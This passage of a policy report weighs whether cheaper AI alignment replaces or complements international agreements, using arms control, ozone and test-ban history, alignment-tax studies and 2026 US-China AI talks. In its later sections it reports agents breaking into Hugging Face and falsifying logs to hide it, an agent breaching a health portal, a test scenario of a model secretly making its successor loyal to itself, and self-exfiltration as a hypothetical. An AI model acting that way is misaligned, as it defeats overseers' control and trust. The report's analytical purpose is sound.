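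Solar and wind power have become much cheaper since Kyoto, so later climate agreements offer a partial test of how cheaper compliance affects treaties. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target. As clean power becomes cheaper, a government can therefore promise larger cuts without giving up more than before. Such a promise is more ambitious, but it does not make the agreement deeper by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Lower prices also did not keep the United States in the agreement. It announced its withdrawal in 2017, later rejoined, and announced its withdrawal again in 2025.

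Solar power fits the substitution claim better than the complement claim. Where it is the cheapest source of electricity, companies will build it with or without a treaty, so international commitments matter more for emissions that are still expensive to avoid. But the evidence is weak, because nobody can observe what targets governments would have set if solar panels had remained expensive. Some of the fall in prices also came from subsidies that governments introduced partly to meet climate goals, so policy helped make compliance cheap here too.

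### Differences from AI

Barrett's pessimism about agreements among many countries may matter less for AI, because only a few states are close to the frontier. If the United States and China were the only two that mattered, neither could free ride on a group that kept cooperating without it.

Other differences make AI a harder case than CFCs. A country that went on using CFCs saved some money but didn't gain the power to dominate its neighbours. A state that skips AI safety may hope for a decisive military lead, and it might accept losing some trade to get one. A trade penalty large enough to deter it might be too costly for other states to impose.

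Compliance with the ozone and tanker rules was also fairly easy to check. Scientists can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, and an inspector can see whether a ship has the required tanks. But a state can train or modify an AI system inside a guarded building without leaving a comparable trace.

Finally, ozone loss was gradual. Scientists found that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984, and governments still had time to agree on a 50% cut, watch substitutes improve and then move to a ban. With AI, the first serious loss of control might be irreversible. That makes it much riskier to start with a shallow agreement and plan to tighten it later, because states might not learn that it's too weak until the catastrophe happens.

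## What arms control shows

Environmental treaties mainly cost their members money, but arms control can require a state to give up some of its military strength, which is closer to what governments fear from restraint in AI. The size of the sacrifice varies widely. In 1963 the nuclear powers gave up one way of testing bombs but kept another, and in 1972 the American and Soviet navies gave up dangerous manoeuvres that neither needed. Limits on whole classes of weapons require much larger sacrifices, and states have seldom agreed to them.

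### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In the 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested most of their nuclear weapons in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive fallout around the world. Public alarm grew after an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the three governments tried to negotiate a ban on all tests but agreed on only a partial one.

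The main obstacle to banning all nuclear tests was underground testing, because a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. A conference of scientists concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb. The same posts would detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and in the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year. By April 1963 the Americans and the British were proposing seven, according to an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three.

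The treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. All three had already tested underground, so they could go on developing weapons. This mattered in Washington because opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that nuclear superiority required tests "in all environments", but they approved the treaty on conditions that covered future testing and better monitoring of other countries' tests.

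Underground testing was easier to accept than giving up tests, but it cost more than testing in the air. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the extra expense helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The burden was also uneven, since by the end of 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union only two.

The next table adds up the three countries' tests, using counts from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), which uses figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The few underwater tests count as atmospheric.

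| | To the end of 1962 | 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atmospheric** | 453 | 4 | 0 |
| **Underground** | 93 | 43 | 1,199 |
| **Total** | 546 | 47 | 1,199 |

The three countries carried out 244 tests from 1954 to 1958, just before a three-year moratorium, and 307 from 1964 to 1968. The Soviet Union carried out 75 in each period. The treaty ended the three countries' atmospheric tests but did not slow weapons development, so it was much closer to a safety-standard agreement than to a pause.

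The Limited Test Ban Treaty demanded little of the United States and the Soviet Union, but that doesn't explain why they signed it in 1963. The United States had proposed a similar ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. By then, the Cuban missile crisis had brought both governments close to nuclear war, and President Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. The American negotiator also believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was building its own nuclear bomb.

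The partial ban was also easy to check. Inspections mattered most for underground tests, so leaving those tests out ended the dispute over inspections, as the encyclopedia entry *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* points out. Because the negotiators solved the problems of cost and verification together by excluding underground tests, it is hard to say how much each problem had held them back.

France's record shows that being able to test underground doesn't by itself stop a country from testing in the atmosphere. France carried out 13 underground tests in Algeria between 1961 and 1966, then moved its testing to the Pacific and exploded 46 bombs in the atmosphere by 1974. Underground testing may have been more difficult at the new site. But France also had not signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so it had made no commitment to stop atmospheric tests.

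### Whether the partial ban delayed a full one

Some critics think the treaty made nuclear tests too tolerable. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, another encyclopedia entry, suggests that public pressure for a comprehensive ban fell once the most visible tests had ended. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes open-air explosions as the most visible and strongly opposed part of the arms race. Burr and Montford add that the treaty made underground tests routine.

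Public opinion influenced governments before 1963. President Eisenhower supported a moratorium on nuclear testing partly because he thought the rest of the world saw Americans as warmongers. Public opinion mattered again in 1991, when people in Soviet Kazakhstan, angry about the health effects of the tests, forced Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk test site. A little over a month later, the Soviet Union announced a moratorium on all its tests. Public pressure seems to have worked best where people could see or feel the damage.

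However, negotiations for a full ban had already failed when fallout was at its worst. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections after the partial treaty and insisted that each country's own seismographs were enough. President Carter tried again from 1977 to 1980, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* attributes his failure to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which soured relations. These obstacles could have delayed a full ban even if the public had stayed angry. The partial treaty probably weakened public pressure, one of the forces that might have overcome them, but nobody can tell whether that delayed a full ban by a few years or by decades.

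The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has still not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet only North Korea has tested since 1998. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* dates the last Soviet test to 1990, the last British one to 1991 and the last American one to 1992, all before negotiations on the treaty began in 1994. New warhead designs were less valuable after the Cold War, and states refrained from testing without a binding agreement.

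AI diplomacy could go the way of the partial test ban. An inexpensive safety standard might prevent the failures that frighten voters while developers continued towards systems that nobody knows how to control. Public support for a pause might then fade before the danger had passed. Whether that would be a loss depends on how well the standard worked. Fallout from the earlier nuclear tests may have killed thousands of people, so allowing more of it in the hope of a better treaty would have been cruel.

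### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the United States to buying these locks for all the nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return.

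Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show why the government acted alone. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make what they called a psychotic attempt to fire one. Kennedy and his national security adviser were worried enough to halt deliveries of nuclear weapons to European allies until there were plans to install the locks.

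The locks were cheap by military standards. doc.surf's *permissive action link*, an unsigned reference entry and not a strong source, puts the cost of fitting them in Europe at $23 million. It also cites the nuclear-safety expert Bruce Blair, who reported that Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and long-range missiles, worried that it might not have the codes when it needed them. The safety tax therefore included both money and a possible loss of readiness. Kennedy's order covered only weapons in Europe, where the risk of losing control was greatest.

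The locks on US nuclear weapons are one of the better historical examples of cheap safety replacing an agreement. A weapon that was stolen or used without authorisation could have started a war that destroyed the United States, so the government had strong reasons of its own to install the locks, and they didn't make the weapons less powerful. An AI developer would have similar reasons to adopt an alignment method that was cheap, didn't slow it down and protected it from a disaster it expected to suffer itself.

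The United States put locks on its own nuclear weapons unilaterally, which did nothing to secure Soviet weapons. American officials described the locks publicly in the early 1960s, partly in the hope that Moscow would install its own, but kept the designs secret. They asked for nothing in exchange for this information, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares knowledge to keep a rival out of a race.

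RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for improving one's own safety by making a competitor safer. But it warns that technical help with AI safety could also advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that discussing risk-management procedures and incident reporting might be wiser. The warning is serious for cheap alignment, since a method may be cheap precisely because it makes AI systems more useful. A government would be much more reluctant to give a rival such a method than to explain how a lock works.

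### Cheap precautions that the superpowers still wrote down

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on inexpensive precautions within eight months, even though states might seem to have no reason to sign such agreements if they would adopt the precautions anyway.

In the Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971, each country promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as it thought necessary. This required almost nothing new, but other clauses were more useful. Each side agreed to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to announce in advance any test of a missile that would fly beyond its territory towards the other country.

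The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with warships that followed each other too closely. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review recent incidents. Inspectors were unnecessary because each captain could see what the other ship was doing.

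These precautions cost little, which made an agreement easier to sign, but an agreement was still necessary because some of them worked only if both sides adopted them. A signal is useless to a captain who doesn't know what it means, and a government that sees an unexpected missile needs to know whether the other side would have warned it about a test. As in the trust games described earlier, an agreement helped by settling what each side could expect of the other.

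States could agree to report AI incidents on the same basis. If a developer lost control of a system that then attacked foreign computers, a prompt and believable warning might keep the victim's government from treating the attack as an act of war. Cheap alignment would make such incidents rarer, but each government would still need to know how the other would act when one occurred. The two 1970s agreements had a modest purpose, though, and did not limit the weapons that made accidents so dangerous.

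### Biological weapons and a low cost that only one side saw

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The United States gave up little by doing so, because germs act slowly and unpredictably and it could still threaten nuclear retaliation. It also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer countries might copy. It had so little to lose that it acted before there was a treaty, and its decision then made a treaty easier to negotiate. The first part of this history therefore fits both claims.

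The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members did not create an inspectorate to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

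American officials concluded that biological weapons were hardly worth having, but Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. The United States kept to its decision to give up the weapons even after it began to suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, because its own reasons hadn't changed. With AI safety, too, one party to a treaty could keep to it while another cheats. A government whose developers find alignment cheap might wrongly assume that its rival has no reason to cheat. The rival may have less skilled researchers, be further behind or believe that an unrestricted system would win a war.

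### When inspections reveal too much

Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but states often refuse them even when they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this refusal is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to make each state's conduct visible enough to deter cheating. But inspectors looking for banned weapons at a base may also learn how to attack it, or discover how weak the country's other forces are. If the inspections one side needs would endanger the other, the two can't agree, even though an agreement would save both sides money and reduce their risk.

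In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and the other watches for signs of it. In each round, a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let G be what the new weapon would gain the cheater, and S the value that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for restraint. If one ignores the discount on future rounds, the state that could cheat keeps its word when

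[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Take λ = 10%, S = 20 and k = 1, all invented values. Suppose that satellites and spies alone would give a 20% chance of detection, and that inspections could raise this to 50% before they revealed enough to invite an attack. The outcome then depends on G:

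| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Chance of detection needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | No agreement |
| 100 | 39% | Agreement with inspections |
| 50 | 11% | Agreement without inspections |

A lower alignment tax reduces what a state gains by skipping safety, so it can move two rivals from the first row to the second or third. It does not affect the 50% ceiling. An inspector who checks whether a developer has run a safety test sees the same building, software and military projects whether the test is cheap or expensive. A lower tax therefore reduces how much inspection the states need, but does not change the danger of any given inspection.

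Even the need for inspection may not fall much. If a state would skip safety mainly to gain a decisive lead that it could lose through even a short delay, G stays high however little the safety work costs. Under a pause agreement, G includes the value of the forbidden AI, which cheap alignment may increase.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that rivals could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying. The watching state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as well as if there had been no agreement. On this theory, what a state gives up by restraining itself matters only because it determines how closely the parties have to watch each other. The argument depends on near-perfect monitoring being possible, which is far from certain for AI.

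### Evidence from warships, missiles and Iraq

Between the two world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on bombers would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections. Its navy warned that inspectors might discover that stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would lose faith in British promises of protection.

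Khrushchev had a similar reason for resisting inspections during the test-ban talks. He often said that three inspections a year would be enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his memoirs he admitted that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness. He was protecting a secret that had little to do with nuclear tests, so a cheaper alternative to testing would not have made it less sensitive.

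The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the danger that inspections will reveal secrets. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft and industrial methods. By the second round, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence. American officials limited the most intrusive access to one production site and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

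Coe and Vaynman also use their theory to explain why inspections failed in Iraq in the 1990s. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, which he had largely done by 1996. But inspectors needed to see sites that included his palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

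These cases support the theory better than a list of signed treaties would, because they include failed negotiations and what officials said in private. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and the test-ban talks partly support them. Eisenhower's second secretary of state was willing to accept imperfect monitoring as long as it discouraged cheating, while conservative senators demanded a system without gaps. Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes arise because states can't safely allow inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory less well. The theory implies that states will reject a treaty they can't monitor well enough, but the United States joined this one anyway, probably because it had so little to lose.

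### Verifying agreements about AI

AI resembles aircraft factories more than battleships. The same chips can run a shopping assistant or plan a military campaign, and the same data centres contain developers' commercial secrets, security flaws and perhaps defence work. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, which are much harder to distinguish from civilian technology.

Agreements on safety standards may be harder to verify than a pause. Under a broad pause, a large cluster of chips training a new model would itself be evidence of a violation. A safety standard allows the training run, so inspectors have to find out whether the developer tested the system properly and acted on the results. A low alignment tax makes such an agreement more attractive, but safe and unsafe projects may look identical from outside, so rivals still need evidence from inside each other's projects.

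*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that reliable risk evaluations could one day be a minimum requirement of such agreements. It also discusses licences built into hardware, which might detect unauthorised code, and recommends exercises in which experts try to evade the checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but they remain hopeful because physical inspections of data centres can often be used instead.

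That substitution is politically difficult because Scher and Thiergart's fallback is the kind of access that Britain refused in the 1930s and Khrushchev refused in the 1960s. They say their approach depends on significant political will, and a low alignment tax might create some of it by making the agreement less burdensome. But a low alignment tax wouldn't reassure a government that feared the theft of its most advanced model.

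More recently, researchers have looked for ways to combine several imperfect checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification, ranging from security features in AI chips to programmes for whistleblowers. Several layers can make cheating difficult even if one fails, but they have to cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones. Ben Harack and co-authors (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, take the view that an AI agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether it can be verified.

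A useful AI counterpart to the missile sensor of 1987 would confirm that a developer had followed an agreed rule without revealing anything about the model's design. A neutral inspectorate could in principle do the same job by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that it was competent, impartial and free of spies, and the experience of Iraq makes that belief harder to sustain. Spending on verification devices could help an agreement as much as further cuts in the cost of alignment, because it would ease a limit on what states can agree to that cheap alignment leaves in place.

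### Why signed treaties are a biased sample

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, mocks the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations going. There is some evidence of reluctance to confront possible violations after the 1963 partial test ban. According to the National Security Archive (2013), underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas that drifted across borders, possibly in breach of the ban, but the superpowers avoided criticising each other publicly.

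The historical record can be misleading if the sceptics are right that states sign treaties mostly where they lose little by holding back. If states highly value ten weapons and hardly want ten others, and sign treaties only about the second ten, researchers will find that treaties requiring little sacrifice go with restraint, even if every state would have held back without them. This is the problem of shallow agreements again. The record alone can't show that either the treaties or the small sacrifice caused the restraint.

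There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Studying only agreements understates the evidence for substitution, because it misses cases in which a cheap precaution made an agreement unnecessary. Permissive action links, for example, don't appear on any list of treaties because the United States installed them without one.

A better test is to compare the same states and the same weapon as circumstances change. Coe and Vaynman make two such comparisons. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in the 1972 SALT I accords, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. The talks on intermediate-range missiles failed with one inspection plan and succeeded with another. Coe and Vaynman attribute both changes to monitoring, so the comparisons are evidence that verification matters but provide little evidence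 about the effect of cheapness.

Isolating the effect of cost would require a case in which restraint became cheaper while monitoring and political relations stayed the same. The partial test ban comes closest. The Soviet Union carried out its first underground test in 1961 and another in 1962, then in 1963 accepted a ban it had been rejecting. But the Cuban missile crisis came between the second test and the treaty, and two explosions do not prove that Soviet scientists could already do underground what they had been doing in the air. The Soviet Union carried out 79 tests in 1962, none in 1963 and only nine in 1964, which suggests that moving its testing underground was difficult at first.

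## What safety costs now and how developers and governments have acted

Researchers can measure part of the alignment tax, which is what developers give up to make a model safe, by comparing the model's test scores before and after safety training. Some of the losses are substantial, though researchers have found several ways to reduce them. The scores don't measure delay, which can matter far more to a company or state in a race.

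### What safety training does to a model's abilities

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the alignment tax to Amanda Askell and colleagues. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they found that modest measures, such as prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, did not reduce the performance of large models.

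A year later OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained on people's ratings of its answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI greatly reduced the drop by mixing some of the original training text back in. The extra training took about 2% of the computing power GPT-3 had needed. It improved the model for most customers, and people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model a hundred times its size.

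Both studies are dated because they tested models much weaker than today's. Many newer systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training such models to reason made them less safe. A second stage of training restored their safety but significantly lowered their accuracy on three reasoning tests.

How much reasoning accuracy the models lost depended on the safety examples used to train them. The DirectRefusal set taught models to refuse harmful requests immediately, while the examples in the SafeChain set included reasoning about the request before the response. DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did but reduced their reasoning accuracy more. *Safety Tax* concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but only when developers train reasoning first and safety second.

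Dai had warned that each new way of building AI might need its own alignment work. Evidence from reasoning models supports him. The alignment tax looked negligible for large models in 2021, but it was significant again once developers changed their training methods.

Researchers soon began to reduce the loss of reasoning ability that safety training causes. Some filter the safety examples for quality, and others freeze the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning while they train the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods help but still leave a slight loss.

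*SAVeR²* (2026), a more recent paper, defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays the same or improves. A model that solves 80% of problems before the training and 76% afterwards has a tax of 4 percentage points. *SAVeR²* tries to avoid the tax by first teaching a model to reason about safety, then choosing training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewarding the model for answers that a program can check.

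This definition is convenient for experiments but too narrow for a race. It compares a model with its earlier version, but a government cares about the best system a careless rival could build. It also leaves out the researchers' wages and the weeks the training takes.

### Teaching safety earlier

Developers usually do safety training last, after a model has learned from an enormous amount of text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether starting sooner would help. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave, so they trained four small models on data that differed only in what it said about AI. They then gave the models questions with one safe and one unsafe answer. In one question, a model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

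For some of the questions, the researchers had written training documents about similar situations. They held back the others to see whether the lesson carried over. The models chose the unsafe answer this often:

| What the model read about AI | Questions with similar training documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
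| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The advantage remained after the usual safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the unsafe answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The method also added little to the cost of training. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, so 1% more text means roughly 200 extra hours, plus the cost of writing the documents. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only during the last tenth of training, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already had. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

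The small loss in performance is encouraging, but these results are weaker evidence about safety. Random guessing would pick the unsafe answer half the time, so the first model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. Choosing the safe answer to a single written question is also much easier than behaving safely through weeks of independent work. The models were far smaller than leading systems, and nobody knows whether the 4-point loss would shrink or grow with size. Even the best model chose the unsafe answer in 6% to 9% of cases, which would be alarming in a system that could do serious damage.

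### Safeguards and researchers' time

Other safeguards require extra computing every time a customer uses the system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic has since reported a version that needs much less computing. An overhead that stays at a fixed percentage would fail Christiano's test, which requires the percentage to fall towards zero as systems improve.

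Alignment also takes skilled labour. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of AI systems that do some of this work, called automated alignment researchers. If these systems become reliable, they could make alignment research much cheaper. But people would still have to check the results, and developers could use similar systems to build more capable AI faster, so a careful developer might still fall just as far behind a reckless rival.

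### The cost of delay

A developer may spend months testing a system, waiting for outside experts or fixing what they find. The estimate Carlsmith cites, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed about every eight months, makes it possible to compare this delay with the other costs. A developer that stands still while its rivals improve at that rate needs extra computing power to match them:

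| Time lost | Extra computing power needed to match rivals |
|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 1% |
| 1 month | 9% |
| 3 months | 30% |
| 6 months | 68% |

By this report's own calculation, the 1% of extra training in Tice and colleagues' experiment delays a developer by half a week. A three-month safety review delays it about 26 times as long. A delay sets a developer back further than this comparison suggests if rivals are also buying more chips, and less if the developer postpones only a release, because it can keep using and improving the system in private.

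An agreement reduces how much a country loses by delaying AI for safety tests. Suppose one country is four months ahead of another. If it alone spends three months on safety tests, its lead shrinks to one month. If both do, its lead stays at four months, and each country loses only three months of the benefits of AI. But the computing for extra training costs a country the same amount whether or not its rival pays for it too.

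Given the measured tax, developers could adopt a method like alignment pretraining without waiting for anyone else. But long reviews set a developer back mainly because rivals don't wait, so they are the part of safety on which developers have the most reason to want an agreement.

### What developers have done alone

If this is right, we would expect developers to adopt cheap precautions on their own and ask for coordination on expensive ones. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds something like this pattern in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three describe capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, and the policies include promises to halt work or withhold a system if the safeguards are missing. The companies have done much less to plan a joint response to an accident that affects everyone.

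Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. A company that slows down, limits its product or keeps an emergency team on standby bears the whole cost, while the benefit is spread across society. Companies will therefore resist real constraints unless they consider the rules fair and technically justified and the same rules bind their competitors. They also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published plan limits what they can do later. Mengesha doesn't measure what any safeguard costs.

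Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. There is a reasonable case for this, since Anthropic's safeguards protect the public less once another developer offers the same dangerous capability. But Anthropic would have little need for the exception if it expected the safeguards to be almost no burden.

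A company can also change its own commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause. A state that withdraws from a treaty, however, has to answer to the other parties.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that set out several steps for the industry. Anthropic took the first step alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other steps call for coordination. Evaluators take up staff time, learn company secrets and may publish embarrassing findings, but they needn't slow development much. The worked game would predict that a company takes a fairly light step like this alone and seeks coordination on the rest.

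Amodei may have had other motives. A leading developer can gain from rules that bind its competitors, and inviting evaluators is good publicity. An open letter is even weaker evidence, because a developer that signs one, such as *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026, gives up almost nothing unless it then slows down.

OpenAI's conduct fits the prediction less well. In 2026 it paused training and shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, although no agreement required either. It accepted these delays alone, even though delay usually sets a developer back more than any other precaution. Shelving the release probably set OpenAI back less than pausing training, since it could keep learning from the model in the meantime.

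One possible explanation is that OpenAI itself now had more to lose from carelessness. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

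A company responsible for such incidents can expect lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. In the worked game with k = 1, a rise in expected harm from 10 to 30 raises the lower limit from 5 to 15, so a state that would have refused a safety tax of 12 will accept it without any agreement, even though the tax itself has not fallen. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, because customers don't want a product they can't control.

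The cases are too few to show how much lowering the cost of safety changes behaviour. They come from a few companies in a single year, and the danger and the cost of caution probably changed together. More capable systems can do more harm, but they also need longer tests, and developers lose more money by holding them back. Anyone who attributes a pause to cheap safety would have to rule out greater danger as the cause.

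### Agreements short of a treaty

Mengesha proposes a less demanding kind of coordination than a binding treaty. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for particular emergencies with a public registry. For example, a company might plan to shut down certain services and warn named organisations within an hour if a model copied itself out of the company's data centre. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

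Such plans are useful only if companies follow them, so Mengesha suggests that each company could put up a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Firms with better plans might get access to public computing or an advantage in bidding for government contracts. Mengesha thinks transparency may improve coordination substantially even without a legal commitment.

The proposal draws on the experiments about catastrophic thresholds. Mengesha says uncertainty about the damage also makes cooperation collapse, but Barrett and Dannenberg did not find this. The registry could reduce a developer's doubts about how others would respond, which would help most if developers are in a trust game. It would not show where the threshold is.

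The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so it tests how far companies will go when they can leave without a legal penalty. High compliance may only mean that the accord asks for things companies were already willing to do, which is the problem Downs and colleagues warned about. A better test would be whether companies keep a promised safeguard after it becomes expensive.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

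The United States and China have so far agreed on measures that require little of either country. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet udn.

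President Trump expected little from the summit with President Xi Jinping that followed. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit nevertheless produced two modest commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the statements in which both governments promise a further exchange on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The most obvious difference is that the American statement uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

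The incident channel resembles the notification clauses of the 1971 Accident Measures Agreement. It requires no limit on anyone's AI, and neither side can create it alone. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Other experts mentioned accidental attacks that shut down a hospital or affected nuclear command systems.

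Even reporting an accident reveals something about what a country's developers are building, and Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore has reason to fear even a short delay.

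By late November, the two governments or their officials had announced four measures:

| Measure | What each side gives up | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Some secrecy about accidents | Both governments announced it in writing |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Some technical knowledge | Bessent expected it to be part of the dialogue |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Possibly some speed in combat | Bessent announced it after the leaders met |
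| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Unknown | Trump announced them without details |

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the exchange of testing methods in a speech on 10 November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

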